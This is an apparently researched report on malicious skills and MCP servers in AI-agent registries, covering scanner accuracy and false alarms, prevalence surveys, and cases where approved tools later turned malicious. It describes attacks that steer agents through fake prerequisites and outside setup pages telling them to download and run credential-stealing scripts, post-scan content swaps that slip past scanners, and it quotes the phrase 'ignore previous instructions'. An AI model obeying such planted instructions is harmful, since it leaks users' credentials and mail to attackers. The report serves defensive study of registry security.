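Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, had two people label 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results, then discuss their disagreements. The labelers judged whether each skill raised a concern that a person should review, which is a broader question than whether it was malicious. They found such a concern in 69 of the 180 skills.

ClawHub's AI-based scanner found an estimated 61% of the skills that needed review, VirusTotal 25% and static analysis 22%. When VirusTotal flagged a skill, the human reviewers agreed only about half the time. An estimated 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged also needed review. These estimates apply to a pool of 276 skills whose exact files Xiong and Zhang could recover, so the rates for the whole registry could differ. VirusTotal is also at a disadvantage in this test because it isn't designed to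 find privacy problems or excessive access.

The most thorough test of whether scanners can identify malicious skills is *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026), in which Yang, Ying and colleagues ran six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. They kept the original labels for skills that researchers had built as attacks, but checked the labels of skills from real registries by hand. They could confirm only 95 of the 157 supposedly malicious skills in one well-known collection.

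The best scanner overall was skill-vetter, a community project that guides a coding agent through a security review. With the small open model Qwen3.6, it caught 93.0% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. Yang and colleagues left out skills that were risky but well-meant and skills whose intent was unclear. Real registries contain many of both, so scanners are probably less accurate there than this test suggests.

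### Why most alarms are false

A scanner this accurate can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm, because malicious tools are rare. Suppose that ClawHub's 206 malicious verdicts were exactly right and the other 67,247 skills were not malicious. Now take a hypothetical scanner that catches 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 7% of the rest:

- It correctly flags 0.90 × 206, or about 185 skills.
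- It wrongly flags 0.07 × 67,247, or about 4,707 skills.
- The share of its alarms that are right is 185 ÷ (185 + 4,707), or about 3.8%.

The scanner therefore raises about 25 false alarms for every malicious skill it finds, and it misses 21 malicious skills. For half of its alarms to be right, it could wrongly flag at most about 0.28% of the non-malicious skills. The true number of malicious skills is uncertain, but even if it were ten times as high, only about 29% of the alarms would be right.

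The next table applies this calculation to some of Yang and colleagues' results. The last column estimates the share of each scanner's alarms that would be correct in a registry where 206 of 67,453 skills are malicious.

| Scanner and AI model | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's static analysis | 7.4% | 0% | No false alarms in the test |
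| SkillSpector, no model | 52.0% | 17.3% | 0.9% |
| SkillSpector, Qwen3.6 | 68.7% | 7.0% | 2.9% |
| SkillSpector, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85.8% | 10.3% | 2.5% |
| SkillSpector, GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% | 1.3% |
| Cisco's scanner, Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% | 1.6% |
| Tencent's A.I.G, GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% | 3.0% |
| skill-vetter, Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% | 4.3% |

In the test, 95.7% of skill-vetter's alarms were correct because 60% of the skills were malicious. A developer could truthfully advertise that figure to a registry with a much smaller share of malicious skills, where about 4% of the scanner's alarms would be correct.

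Evidence from real registries fits the calculation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, searched 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns and flagged 4,287. They ran the flagged skills in isolation, reviewed the ones that behaved suspiciously, and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 3.7% of those flagged. Some of the others may have been malicious but not behaved suspiciously during the runs, which lasted at most a minute each.

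A scanner that flags fewer skills can have a much higher share of correct alarms. *MalSkills* (2026) describes one that flagged only 620 of 150,108 real skills, and two reviewers confirmed 400 of those (65%) as malicious. Nobody knows how many malicious skills it missed. When Yang and colleagues tested ClawHub's static analysis, counting only its malicious verdicts as alarms, it raised no false alarms but missed more than nine in ten attacks.

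Scores also vary greatly with the choice of test skills. SkillSpector without an AI model caught about half the malicious skills in the test by Yang and colleagues, but none of 839 in a test for *MaliciousSkillBench*. It wrongly flagged only three of 545 harmless skills in the second test, where scanners saw each skill's main text but no bundled files. Results from a scanner's own developers need particular care. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) reports that A.I.G, using the strongest models, caught nearly every malicious skill in its developers' own benchmark. Yang and colleagues, using other models and a wider mix of skills, found that it caught at most 87.5%.

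### What causes false alarms

Workloft, a small company that uses AI agents, published two tests of SkillSpector on its own software. Both tests cover only one company's skills and used SkillSpector without an AI model, and nobody outside the company checked them, so they are best read as case studies.

*A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete* (Churchill, September 2026) reports that nearly all 15 flagged skills were official plugins from the companies that made Workloft's tools. The scanner, SkillSpector, flagged one for prompt injection because it contained the phrase "ignore previous instructions". The plugin quoted the phrase to warn the agent not to obey it.

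The second test covered 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, read all 276 findings that SkillSpector rated high or critical, after setting aside one rule that had fired thousands of times on outside code. None identified anything malicious. Seven described real weaknesses or deliberately broad settings, and the other 269 were wrong. Workloft then planted ten malicious skills. Blocking anything with a high or critical finding stopped nine of them, but would also have blocked 41 of the 107 harmless items.

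Yang and colleagues found similar mistakes on a larger scale. More than a third of the findings behind false alarms concerned access to credentials or local data. For example, a scanner blocked a skill for making phone calls because it sent a secret key to an outside service, but that service had issued the key and needed it to identify the user. The scanner correctly detected a sensitive action but did not check whether the skill's job required it.

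More context can clear up many of these cases. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) examined 2,887 pairings of a flagged skill with the GitHub project containing it, checking whether the project's code and documentation explained the skill's behaviour. Only 15 still looked suspicious. However, older and more popular projects were scored as less suspicious, so the method could underrate the risk of a malicious skill inside an established project. Holzbauer and colleagues describe the score as a way to decide what to check first.

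### What an AI judge adds and risks

An AI model can check whether a skill's behaviour makes sense for its stated purpose, which fixed rules do badly. In the test by Yang and colleagues, adding a model to Cisco's scanner raised the share of malicious skills it caught from 36.1% to at least 88.1%. The cost is modest, at about 16 cents per skill for SkillSpector with GPT-5.4. At that rate, scanning all 67,453 skills in the ClawHub dataset would cost about $11,000.

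ClawHub's judge filters the scanners' alarms and also flags skills on its own. It rated 13,633 skills clean despite a SkillSpector warning, and it rated 5,333 suspicious that no scanner had flagged. It also rated 50 skills malicious without any scanner's support, based on evidence such as their origin and moderation history. OpenClaw gives the example of a skill with 173 SkillSpector findings that the judge rated only suspicious. These decisions may well be improvements, but without human labels nobody can tell how many were right.

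A judge can also dismiss a real attack. The AI-based scanners tested by Yang and colleagues had usually detected the harmful content in the malicious skills they missed. Depending on the scanner, 64% to 90% of the misses happened because it rated the problem's severity too low or dropped the finding during its own review. A better model might not fix this if the scanner's instructions define an attack too narrowly.

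A scanner's accuracy can depend heavily on the model it uses. Switching skill-vetter from Qwen3.6 to the more expensive GPT-5.4 raised its false alarms from 6.3% to 30.8% of harmless skills while barely improving detection. Yang and colleagues then rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to distinguish attacks from poor documentation and ordinary security flaws. On one new set of 150 harmless skills, the new instructions cut GPT-5.4's false alarms from an average of 66 to about nine. The scanner also missed fewer attacks.

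AI-based scanners don't always give the same verdict on the same skill, so a developer's unchanged skill could fail one scan and pass the next. Yang and colleagues ran several scanners three times with Qwen3.6 on the same skills. On the hardest collection of real skills, SkillSpector changed its verdict at least once for 57% of them and A.I.G for 64%. The scanners' overall accuracy changed much less, so a registry that tracked only average scores could overlook the problem.

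Yang and colleagues also cite several studies showing that attackers can make malicious skills that evade scanners.

Running a skill as well as reading it can reduce false alarms. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) compared Cisco's AI-assisted scanner with a new system that also runs each skill. Both caught 68 of 80 malicious skills, but the new system wrongly flagged five harmless skills, compared with 40 for Cisco's. Those five were still about 8% of the harmless skills in the test, too high a rate for a registry to block every skill flagged. Koc and colleagues consider running skills the most accurate signal of risk but difficult to afford for a whole registry.

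### Blocking, warning or asking a person

*SkillAudit* (2026) argues that a security scanner should accept more false alarms because missing a real problem is worse. Its scanner found 90.9% of 186 problems planted by experts, but it also over-reported minor ones. Whether the extra false alarms are worthwhile depends on what the registry does with an alarm.

If the hypothetical scanner blocked every skill it flagged, it would block about 25 harmless skills for each malicious one. Blocking every skill that SkillSpector flagged would have removed almost half of ClawHub. Churchill concludes that companies should never let such a scanner block installations automatically and should read its findings themselves.

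A warning does less damage when it is wrong, but users may soon stop reading warnings that appear too often. ClawHub's judge rated 37.8% of skills suspicious, and few users have the time or knowledge to investigate each warning.

Holding flagged tools for a human reviewer makes better use of an imperfect scanner. The hypothetical scanner flags 7% of the registry, including 90% of the malicious skills. Assuming, for illustration, that each review takes 15 minutes, one person would need about 31 working weeks to check all 4,892 flagged skills, compared with more than eight years to check the whole registry.

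Kraishan checked 294 findings from a scanner that looks for security weaknesses in MCP servers, and 56% were correct. For weaknesses visible in a single line of code, such as a dependency whose version isn't pinned, 79% to 93% were correct. For those that depended on how the program later used a piece of data, only 17% to 24% were. A registry would do better to measure accuracy separately for each type of finding than to set one pass mark for all of them. It could then block tools automatically for the types that are rarely wrong and send the unreliable ones to a person.

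## How many malicious tools have public registries let in?

Estimates of the share of malicious or unsafe skills in public registries range from 0.16% to nearly half. When researchers check suspicious skills by hand, they usually confirm fewer than 2% of their sample as malicious. The main exception is ClawHub in early February 2026, when a single campaign accounted for nearly 12% of its skills.

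### ClawHub's first weeks

Holzbauer and colleagues report that ClawHub initially required publishers to log in with a GitHub account but required no formal review of their skills. By early February it listed 2,857 skills. Koi (2026), a security company, audited all of them and found 341 malicious skills, each validated by a researcher. Koi attributed 335 of these to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

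The ClawHavoc skills posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, YouTube summarisers and connectors for Google Workspace. Another 29 imitated ClawHub's name. The skills' documentation looked professional but told users to install another program first. On Macs, that program was Atomic Stealer, malware that steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets and rents for $500 to $1,000 a month. The skill files contained no malware, only directions to it. VirusTotal (2026) described a skill that used the same trick.

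By 16 February Koi had raised its count to 824 malicious skills. ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills by then, so the malicious share fell from 11.9% to about 7.7%. Koi doesn't say whether a person validated each of the later findings.

Other early audits produced widely different results. Unit 42 reports that the security company Bitdefender found malicious payloads in about 17% of the ClawHub skills it analysed. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 publicly available skills, classified only 49 (1.9%) as likely to be malicious. Timing may explain part of the gap, since an audit of available skills misses any that the registry has already removed.

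### What got through after scanning began

OpenClaw responded in February by having VirusTotal scan every skill. It also rescanned all active skills daily, according to IT Digest, and warned that scanning was "not a silver bullet". It appointed an outside security adviser and promised a formal process for handling security reports, with set response times.

Unit 42 then found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May:

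- Two posed as assistants for financial traders and used a fake prerequisite to install password-stealing software on Macs. ClawHub's audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other, although more than 300 ClawHavoc skills had followed the same pattern.
- One exploited a limit in how scanners process files. The software company JFrog had disclosed it publicly in March, but users could still download it in mid-May.
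- One gave financial advice and always recommended products through affiliate links. Its developer could change the products remotely.
- One had users' agents pool cryptocurrency to launch a new token, which its operator bought first at the lowest price.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts that Unit 42 named. The last two contained no conventional malware, so a narrower definition of a malicious skill might have excluded them. The scanners missed some attacks, but we can't tell how often because Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined.

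Scan results suggest ClawHub may have improved. VirusTotal flagged 36.2% of the ClawHub skills (4,421 of 12,213) for which Holzbauer and colleagues had its results around early March. In Koc and colleagues' dataset from 31 May, the share was 7.75%. The number of flagged skills had grown by less than a fifth, while the number of skills had grown more than fivefold. Better screening could explain the lower share, but so could a change in what VirusTotal flags.

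### The main surveys

In a technical report for the security company Snyk, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) scanned 3,984 skills. Nearly all came from ClawHub, including some that the registry had since removed. They confirmed by hand that 76 were malicious but did not have time to review everything their scanner had flagged. Eight of the 76 were still available when the report was published on 5 February.

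Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger survey, *Agent Skills in the Wild*, of 31,132 skills collected in December 2025 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two registries that mostly index skills from GitHub. They found at least one "vulnerability" in 26.1% of the skills. They used that word for deliberate malice, careless code and patterns that could enable harm, and acknowledged that their scanner could not reliably tell these apart. In a test against hand-labelled skills, 86.7% of the scanner's alarms were correct by this broad definition.

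A month later, Liu and colleagues, whose team included some of the same members, studied the same two registries. They ran suspicious skills in isolation, and 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers independently reviewed each of these, and the team confirmed 157 of 98,380 skills as malicious. The registries later removed all 157.

The highest count of malicious skills comes from JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (May 2026), which reports 969 in ClawHub and Skills.sh after many false alarms were removed. JFrog found them early in the year but doesn't say how many skills it scanned. If it scanned all of the roughly 105,000 skills that the two registries listed in early March, the rate would be 0.9%.

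The table compares these surveys with *MalSkills*, whose scanner covered seven registries, and with the flags that ClawHub itself displayed in March.

| Source | Sample | What it counted | How it confirmed cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | All 2,857 ClawHub skills, early February 2026 | Malicious skills | A researcher validated each | 341 (11.9%) |
| Koi, update | More than 10,700 ClawHub skills, 16 February 2026 | Malicious skills | Not stated | 824 (about 7.7%) |
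| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 ClawHub skills | Likely malicious skills | Audit against a standard list of AI risks | 49 (1.9%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 skills, early February 2026 | Malicious skills | Manual review of some flagged skills | 76 (1.9%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | The same 3,984 skills | Critical security issues | Scanner only | 534 (13.4%) |
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 skills, December 2025 | Malice, carelessness or risky patterns | Scanner, tested on a labelled sample | 26.1% |
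| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills, January 2026 | Intentional abuse | Test runs, then two reviewers | 157 (0.16%) |
| *MalSkills* | 150,108 skills | Malicious skills | Two reviewers, with a third for disagreements | 400 (0.27%) |
| JFrog | ClawHub and Skills.sh, early 2026; number not given | Skills with high-impact malicious payloads | False alarms filtered out | 969 |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | ClawHub's own scan reports, March 2026 | Skills flagged by a scanner | None | 46.8% |

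There is much less evidence on MCP servers. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite an early study that found 7.2% of servers vulnerable and 5.5% with signs of tool poisoning, but they don't say whether anyone confirmed malicious intent. JFrog reports more than 20 critical flaws in MCP servers in 2025 that let outsiders run code, but these were bugs in legitimate software. No MCP survey seems comparable to the skill studies, which used large samples and confirmed malicious cases by hand.

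Many of these companies sell protection against the malicious tools they report. Koi's audit promotes its own scanner, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend Snyk's, and JFrog's *Scanning AI Agent Skills* describes a commercial one. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which now lists Koi's software among its products, so two of the main accounts of ClawHub's problems come from commercially linked sources. These companies benefit from alarming figures, though the figures may still be accurate. Koi published the names of the malicious skills, and ClawHub has since removed the skills from the early campaigns or marked them as malicious.

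### Why the figures differ so much

The largest difference between estimates comes from counting flawed tools along with malicious ones. The two studies led by Liu used the same registries a month apart, yet one result is about 160 times the other. The first study counts skills that request too much access, while the second does not. Legitimate security tools also inflate the broader figure because software for testing break-ins resembles software for carrying them out. Liu, Wang and colleagues' scanner flagged 67.4% of the security skills in a sample sorted by purpose.

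*Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) argues that earlier studies had not measured harmful intent and risky capabilities separately across the same marketplace. It also describes a study of 473 popular skills, most of which could carry out a malicious action in some configuration. That result concerns what an attacker might make a skill do, so it isn't a count of malicious skills.

A single scan can produce several headline figures. In Snyk's data, 1.9% of skills were confirmed malicious, 13.4% had critical issues and 36.8% had issues of any severity. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) quotes a fourth figure, 7.1%, for skills that expose credentials. The title of a Snyk blog post (2026) refers to 1,467 "malicious payloads", but in the full report 1,467 is the number of skills with issues of any kind.

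The highest rates come from unconfirmed scanner flags. Holzbauer and colleagues report that marketplace scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. Their own figure of 0.52% is a share of already flagged cases, not of all skills, and it excludes ClawHub.

Mass uploads can also dominate a count. Without ClawHavoc, Koi would have found six malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%. That is close to the 0.16% and 0.27% found in the two largest surveys with manual review. One actor accounted for 54.1% of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed in their second study. According to *MalSkillBench*, its 703 malicious skills from ClawHub reflect a few large campaigns rather than the full range of possible attacks.

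Attackers can easily upload many malicious skills by copying one and changing its name slightly. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues count such copies separately if they have different names or publishers. Counting them this way is right for estimating how likely a user is to come across a malicious listing, but it greatly overstates the number of attackers. A registry could also remove hundreds of listings by recognising one campaign and still miss a single unusual attack.

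The low figures are probably underestimates. Liu and colleagues checked 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills that their second study had not confirmed, and 1.9% were attacks that the test had missed. At that rate, about 78 of the 4,130 would be attacks, raising the overall share from 0.16% to about 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that never activated during the test. Liu and colleagues don't say how many of those were harmful, so the true figure could be considerably higher.

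Definitions of "malicious" can also depend on whether a skill hides its purpose. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) confirmed 131 malicious skills and classed 82 as hidden, meaning they had a harmless cover story. Counting only hidden attacks would therefore lower the total by more than a third.

### Listings, downloads and victims

A malicious listing does harm only if someone uses it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues saw many malicious skills with significant download counts before their removal, but they warn that publishers can inflate those counts. Security researchers also download skills, so a download doesn't necessarily mean that someone was harmed.

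Even a genuine download doesn't prove that an attack succeeded. A ClawHavoc skill put the person who downloaded it at risk only if they or their agent installed the fake prerequisite. The agent might have refused, or antivirus software might have blocked the program. None of the surveys measures how many people lost passwords or money. Unit 42 found that a server used in the early campaigns was still active more than three months after it was exposed, which suggests that attackers still thought it was worth running but doesn't show how many people they robbed.

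Investigators have sometimes measured harm more directly in older package registries, where the number of malicious packages was a poor guide to the damage. JFrog describes one campaign in which eight packages leaked 83,000 passwords, keys and other secrets. Another campaign published about 80,000 packages that contained no direct attack on users. If skills follow the same pattern, a single compromised skill with many users could do more damage than all 335 ClawHavoc listings.

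### Have curated tiers had fewer incidents?

Nobody seems to have measured this. The second study by Liu and colleagues excluded official curated collections, and the other surveys don't compare confirmed malicious tools by tier.

The closest evidence concerns popularity, though popular skills aren't necessarily curated. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical issues in the 100 most used skills on Skills.sh, but found them in 13.4% of their main sample. They caution against comparing the two registries because they didn't scan all of Skills.sh. Holzbauer and colleagues found a much smaller difference within Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 16.2% of skills with more than 1,000 installations, compared with 19.3% of all skills. Many of those flags were probably false alarms, so neither result shows how often popular skills are malicious.

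Registry-wide security checks don't keep out every attack. *MalSkills* found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in ClawHub, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, whose operators all say they check skills. Measuring how many attacks the checks prevented would require a comparison with a similar registry that had no checks.

Finding no malicious tools in a small curated tier would also be weak evidence that curation works. Suppose that 0.2% of tools are malicious and that curation has no effect. A tier of 300 tools, about the size of Docker's catalogue, would have about a 55% chance of containing no malicious tools. The tier would need about 1,500 tools for that chance to fall to 5%. A fair comparison would also account for how many people use each tool, since a curated tier could have fewer malicious tools but more victims per malicious tool.

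## What happens when a tool changes after approval?

Like a survey of malicious tools, a review can detect only what is present on the day of the examination. When a registry approves a time-zone converter, it approves the files, descriptions and behaviour that its scanners and reviewers saw. Any of these can change the next day while the label beside the converter's name stays the same.

### How an approved tool changes

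| What changes | Who can change it | Does the tool's own package change? |
|---|---|---|
| The version | The publisher | Yes |
| A dependency, meaning other software that the tool needs | The dependency's maker | No |
| A remote server | The server's operator | No, and users may have no package at all |
| Outside content that the agent reads while working | Whoever controls the page or file | No |

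If the converter always installs the newest version of a calendar library, for example, the library's maker can change what the converter does without the converter's developer knowing. Unit 42 also describes real attacks in which ClawHub skills sent Mac users to text-sharing sites, which let the attackers replace their malware without editing the published skill.

A tool's owner can also change. A developer may sell a project, hand it to a new maintainer or have the account stolen, and the new owner inherits the tool's name and reputation. Holzbauer and colleagues found a related weakness in Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, whose installers download skills from GitHub instead of from a stored copy. If a GitHub user changes their account name, a stranger may be able to register the old name and recreate the repository. GitHub prevents this only for repositories that have passed a certain number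 of downloads.

Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills that pointed to seven repositories open to this kind of takeover. They registered the abandoned account names so that nobody else could use them. The affected skills on Skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads, and the most popular had 2,032. ClawHub is less exposed because it hosts its own copies.

### The email server that copied every message

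The npm package postmark-mcp let AI agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. It first appeared on 15 September 2025, according to Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025). ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. That version added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address. The package had disappeared from npm by 25 September.

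Several organisations confirmed the change independently. Snyk compared versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18 and found that the hidden recipient was the only notable difference. In a public malware record, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), Google's open-source security team also dates the malicious behaviour to version 1.0.16. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package.

The extent of the harm is much less certain. Koi, which detected the change, estimated that about 300 organisations were leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It based this on 1,500 downloads a week and guesses about how many users were active and how much email they sent. ThaiCERT gives a total of just over 1,643 downloads. Koi also says the tool had become part of developers' daily work over 15 clean versions, but according to Snyk's dates, those versions all came out within about two days.

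An agent using the package had no way to notice the theft. In the code Snyk published, the tool's inputs didn't include the hidden address, and its success message named only the intended recipient.

### AIR's test with a changing web page

On 22 June 2026, the security firm AIR published the results of an experiment. It had built a skill, `brand-landingpage`, that helped users design a web page. The skill's files contained nothing malicious, but they sent the agent to an outside page, which AIR controlled, for setup instructions.

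According to The Hacker News (2026), the maintainers of a popular GitHub collection accepted the skill, and AIR advertised it on Instagram. After people installed it, AIR changed the outside page so that agents would download and run a script that sent AIR only the user's email address. AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, and that every scanner it tried had rated the skill safe.

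Other sources support parts of this account. Hoppe's *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (2026) traced the submission on GitHub and found the skill still available there on 23 September. Gen Agent Trust Hub's 2 May audit, *brand-landingpage* (2026), gave the skill a "Pass" but noted that it involved external downloads.

Nobody outside AIR has confirmed the figure of 26,000. The registry's page, skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026), shows 39,900 installs, but that doesn't show how many agents followed the changed instructions. Install counts can also be unreliable. Orca Security found that anyone could inflate them on a prominent skill marketplace it didn't name.

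AIR sells protection for agents, so it has a commercial interest in the result. *Partnering with Air*, by its investor Sequoia Capital, reports a later and larger claim that 925 skills relied on dead links and that AIR gained control of about 134,000 agents by registering those links. That figure also comes from the company.

Regardless of either number, a reviewer approves the contents of a package, but an agent may give the same authority to any outside source it reads on the package's instructions. Approval is therefore dependable only if someone also controls or checks those sources.

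### Clones that turned malicious

The largest of the three cases involved copies of skills for Paperclip, a popular AI tool. Zenity's *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports that an attacker created a look-alike GitHub organisation on 2 July 2026 and copied Paperclip's code into it. By 5 July, the copied skills had begun to collect installs on Skills.sh. Their files were still identical to the originals, so a scanner would have been right to pass them that day.

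On 11 July the attacker added a setup document with instructions for agents to download and run a program from an outside server. The program collected login keys, cloud credentials and other secrets. The skills were among the registry's trending listings that day and again later in July. By 2 August, the install counters for the whole family totaled more than 1.7 million.

Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, says this total isn't a count of unique users. Many of the skills referred to one another, so one person may have installed several, and Zenity doesn't know how many people lost credentials. The evidence for the attack itself is stronger, because Zenity ran the skills in isolation and observed them collecting credentials, and archived pages show them on the trending list. Vercel, which runs Skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills and repositories within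 12 hours of Zenity's report.

TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* adds that Zenity found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills.

### Pinning and hashes

Pinning fixes an installation to one exact version, so later changes don't arrive unnoticed. Someone who had pinned postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15 would not have received the hidden recipient. An application can also compare the file's hash with the approved one to detect whether somebody has replaced the file without changing its version number. For a skill on GitHub, pinning to an exact commit would help against the takeovers that Holzbauer and colleagues describe, because a stranger's recreated repository would not contain that commit.

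Pinning a tool's version doesn't automatically pin its dependencies. Postmark now pins all three direct dependencies of its genuine MCP server to exact versions, but those packages may have dependencies of their own, which need a lockfile or a similar record.

Pinning has no effect on a remote server or an outside page. AIR could have changed its instructions even if every user had pinned the skill. Some registries don't offer pinning. On the marketplace that Orca Security tested, the update command fetched the newest version of every installed skill at once, and users couldn't review the changes first.

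### A new scan for every version

The same marketplace scanned skills when it first listed them and again when they became popular. Between scans, it kept showing the old clean result even if the skill had changed. Orca Security exploited this gap by publishing a harmless skill, waiting for it to pass the scan, and then adding malicious instructions.

Scanning every version closes the gap and lets the scanner compare the new version with an earlier one. A line that adds an outside recipient is easier to notice when it is the only change than among hundreds of lines in a first submission. Koi says its system flagged postmark-mcp because the package's behaviour had changed. But repeated scans still miss some attacks, and a scan of the package can't show what an outside page will contain later.

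### Anthropic's rules for plugin updates

Anthropic combines new scans with human review. A plugin's listing follows one branch or tag in a GitHub repository. The directory checks that branch or tag for new commits on a schedule. If the developer has set up notifications from GitHub, it also checks whenever they push a change. The directory then validates and scans the newest commit.

By default, a reviewer publishes every version of a tool, including updates. Anthropic can relax this rule so that a reviewer publishes only the first version, or lets the developer publish even that one. In both cases, later versions that pass can go live automatically unless the developer turns automatic publishing off.

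Suppose version 1.4 of a scheduling plugin is live and its developer releases version 1.5. The directory keeps serving version 1.4 if Anthropic holds version 1.5 for a reviewer or if version 1.5 fails. After a failed security scan, later versions must also wait until a reviewer clears the plugin. This prevents an attacker from repeatedly altering a malicious update until one variant passes and goes live automatically.

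This protects users from bad updates, but it can delay good ones. If version 1.4 has a security flaw and the scanner wrongly rejects the fix, users keep the flawed version until someone at Anthropic intervenes.

Automatic publishing avoids some of that delay by skipping human review, so a malicious update that passed the scan would reach users without anyone at Anthropic reading it. Since the directory follows the repository, an attacker who could add code to the tracked branch would not need access to the developer's Anthropic account.

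Anthropic doesn't let developers move an existing listing to another repository or folder. This prevents them from swapping an approved plugin for an unrelated project, but a new owner of the same repository could still change its contents.

Remote connectors have no comparable safeguard, and Anthropic's warning about later changes applies even to Verified ones. Their code runs on the developer's machines, so the directory can't keep serving the last approved version. An update to a plugin's written instructions may therefore wait for review while changes to the server that does most of the plugin's work take effect immediately.

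### Alerts and bans on outside instructions

An application can save each tool's description and inputs, then ask the user to approve any changes. This also works for remote servers. If a time-zone converter's description changed to include a passage about email, an alert could stop the attack before the model read the new text.

Such an alert would have missed postmark-mcp, because the hidden recipient was in the program and not in anything shown to the model. It could also have missed the Paperclip clones if it compared only names and descriptions, since the malicious command was in a separate setup document. Harmless edits would also set off alerts, which users may soon ignore, as with scanner warnings.

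Anthropic's ban on fetching behavioural instructions from outside addresses the weakness AIR's test exposed more directly, but violations are hard to recognise. Hoppe notes that an honest developer could have written the same setup steps for a new design tool. AIR's skill differed only in that its documentation link led to an address owned by AIR rather than by the tool's maker.

A stricter registry could require developers to include the documentation in the package. Reviewers could then read it, and a hash would reveal any change. The copy would become outdated, though, and the agent might still look up newer instructions online. Checking files can't prevent that, so the application would have to restrict which sites the agent can reach.

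### Waiting before an update

Users or registries can also wait before accepting a new release, hoping someone else will find any malware first. The next table shows how long they would have needed to wait in four cases. The two PyPI packages came from the attacker behind the Paperclip clones.

| Malicious release | First available | Time until detection or removal |
|---|---|---|
| `paperclip-ai` on PyPI | 20 July 2026 | Within an hour |
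| `browser-use-headless` on PyPI | 13 July 2026 | Under two hours |
| `postmark-mcp` 1.0.16 on npm | 17 September 2025 | Up to eight days |
| Paperclip clones on Skills.sh | 11 July 2026 | About three weeks |

A one-day delay would have been long enough for researchers to identify both PyPI packages. A one-week delay might have ended just before the public warnings about postmark-mcp, and it would have done nothing against the clones. PyPI packages probably get faster scrutiny because more researchers and automated systems watch them.

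Waiting helps only if someone examines the release in the meantime. If every user waited a week and nobody scanned the new version, the attack would start a week later. A delay also doesn't work for an outside page that has no version number or release date.

### How a removal reaches users

Removing a tool takes several steps, often carried out by different organisations. The Model Context Protocol project says that someone who finds a malicious server in the official MCP Registry should report it both to the registry and to the service that hosts its package, such as npm. If the registry's maintainers agree, they change the entry's status to "deleted", but the metadata stays readable under the project's policy.

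Subregistries need that record to find out about the removal. Code in a copy of the registry's repository on GitCode shows that the results of a request for recent changes always include deleted servers. A subregistry that checks every hour could therefore learn of a removal within about an hour. But the Model Context Protocol project only recommends that subregistries keep each server's status up to date, and lets them decide whether to drop deleted servers. A subregistry that ignores the change can keep offering the malicious server.

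The official registry doesn't store the package itself, so people can still install it directly unless npm or another host also removes it. Fast detection doesn't guarantee fast removal. Researchers identified the two malicious PyPI packages on the days they appeared, but Zenity reports that both recorded downloads until 26 July.

Deleting a package also leaves installed copies in place. Koi and Snyk warned that postmark-mcp would keep running on users' computers after it disappeared from npm. Zenity warned that the Paperclip clones' instructions might survive in other repositories, in catalogues and on users' machines. Anyone who ran one of these tools also needs to replace any credentials it could have read, because stolen credentials can still be used after the tool is uninstalled.

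To fully revoke a tool, the application would have to check its installed tools against a current list of withdrawn ones and disable any matches. Anthropic's directory offers partial revocation. When a developer asks to delist a plugin, users stop receiving updates, including security fixes, and Claude may remove their installed copies, though the change can take time to reach every app.

A remote off switch could interrupt work for everyone using a legitimate tool if the operator disabled the tool by mistake or an attacker gained control of the switch. But a brief mistaken interruption is usually less harmful than letting a tool steal credentials, provided the operator can quickly restore legitimate tools.

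### Pinning and urgent security fixes

The main argument against pinning is that it preserves flaws as well as safe behaviour. Someone who pinned the faulty version of mcp-remote, for example, would have stayed vulnerable to malicious servers after a fix was available. Automatic updates would have delivered the fix sooner, but also the hidden recipient in postmark-mcp.

A sensible compromise is to pin tools by default, delay routine updates by a few days and apply confirmed security fixes sooner. The confirmation should come from a source other than the developer, such as a public vulnerability database, because an attacker could describe a malicious release as an urgent fix. The registry or the user's company would also need to watch for flaws in pinned versions, since few individual users will.

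Reviewing updates takes the most effort for tools with access to email, files or credentials, because both a malicious update and an unfixed flaw can cause serious harm. For those tools, someone should read the changes before accepting even an urgent fix. A small local converter with no access to private data could stay on the same version for years with little risk.

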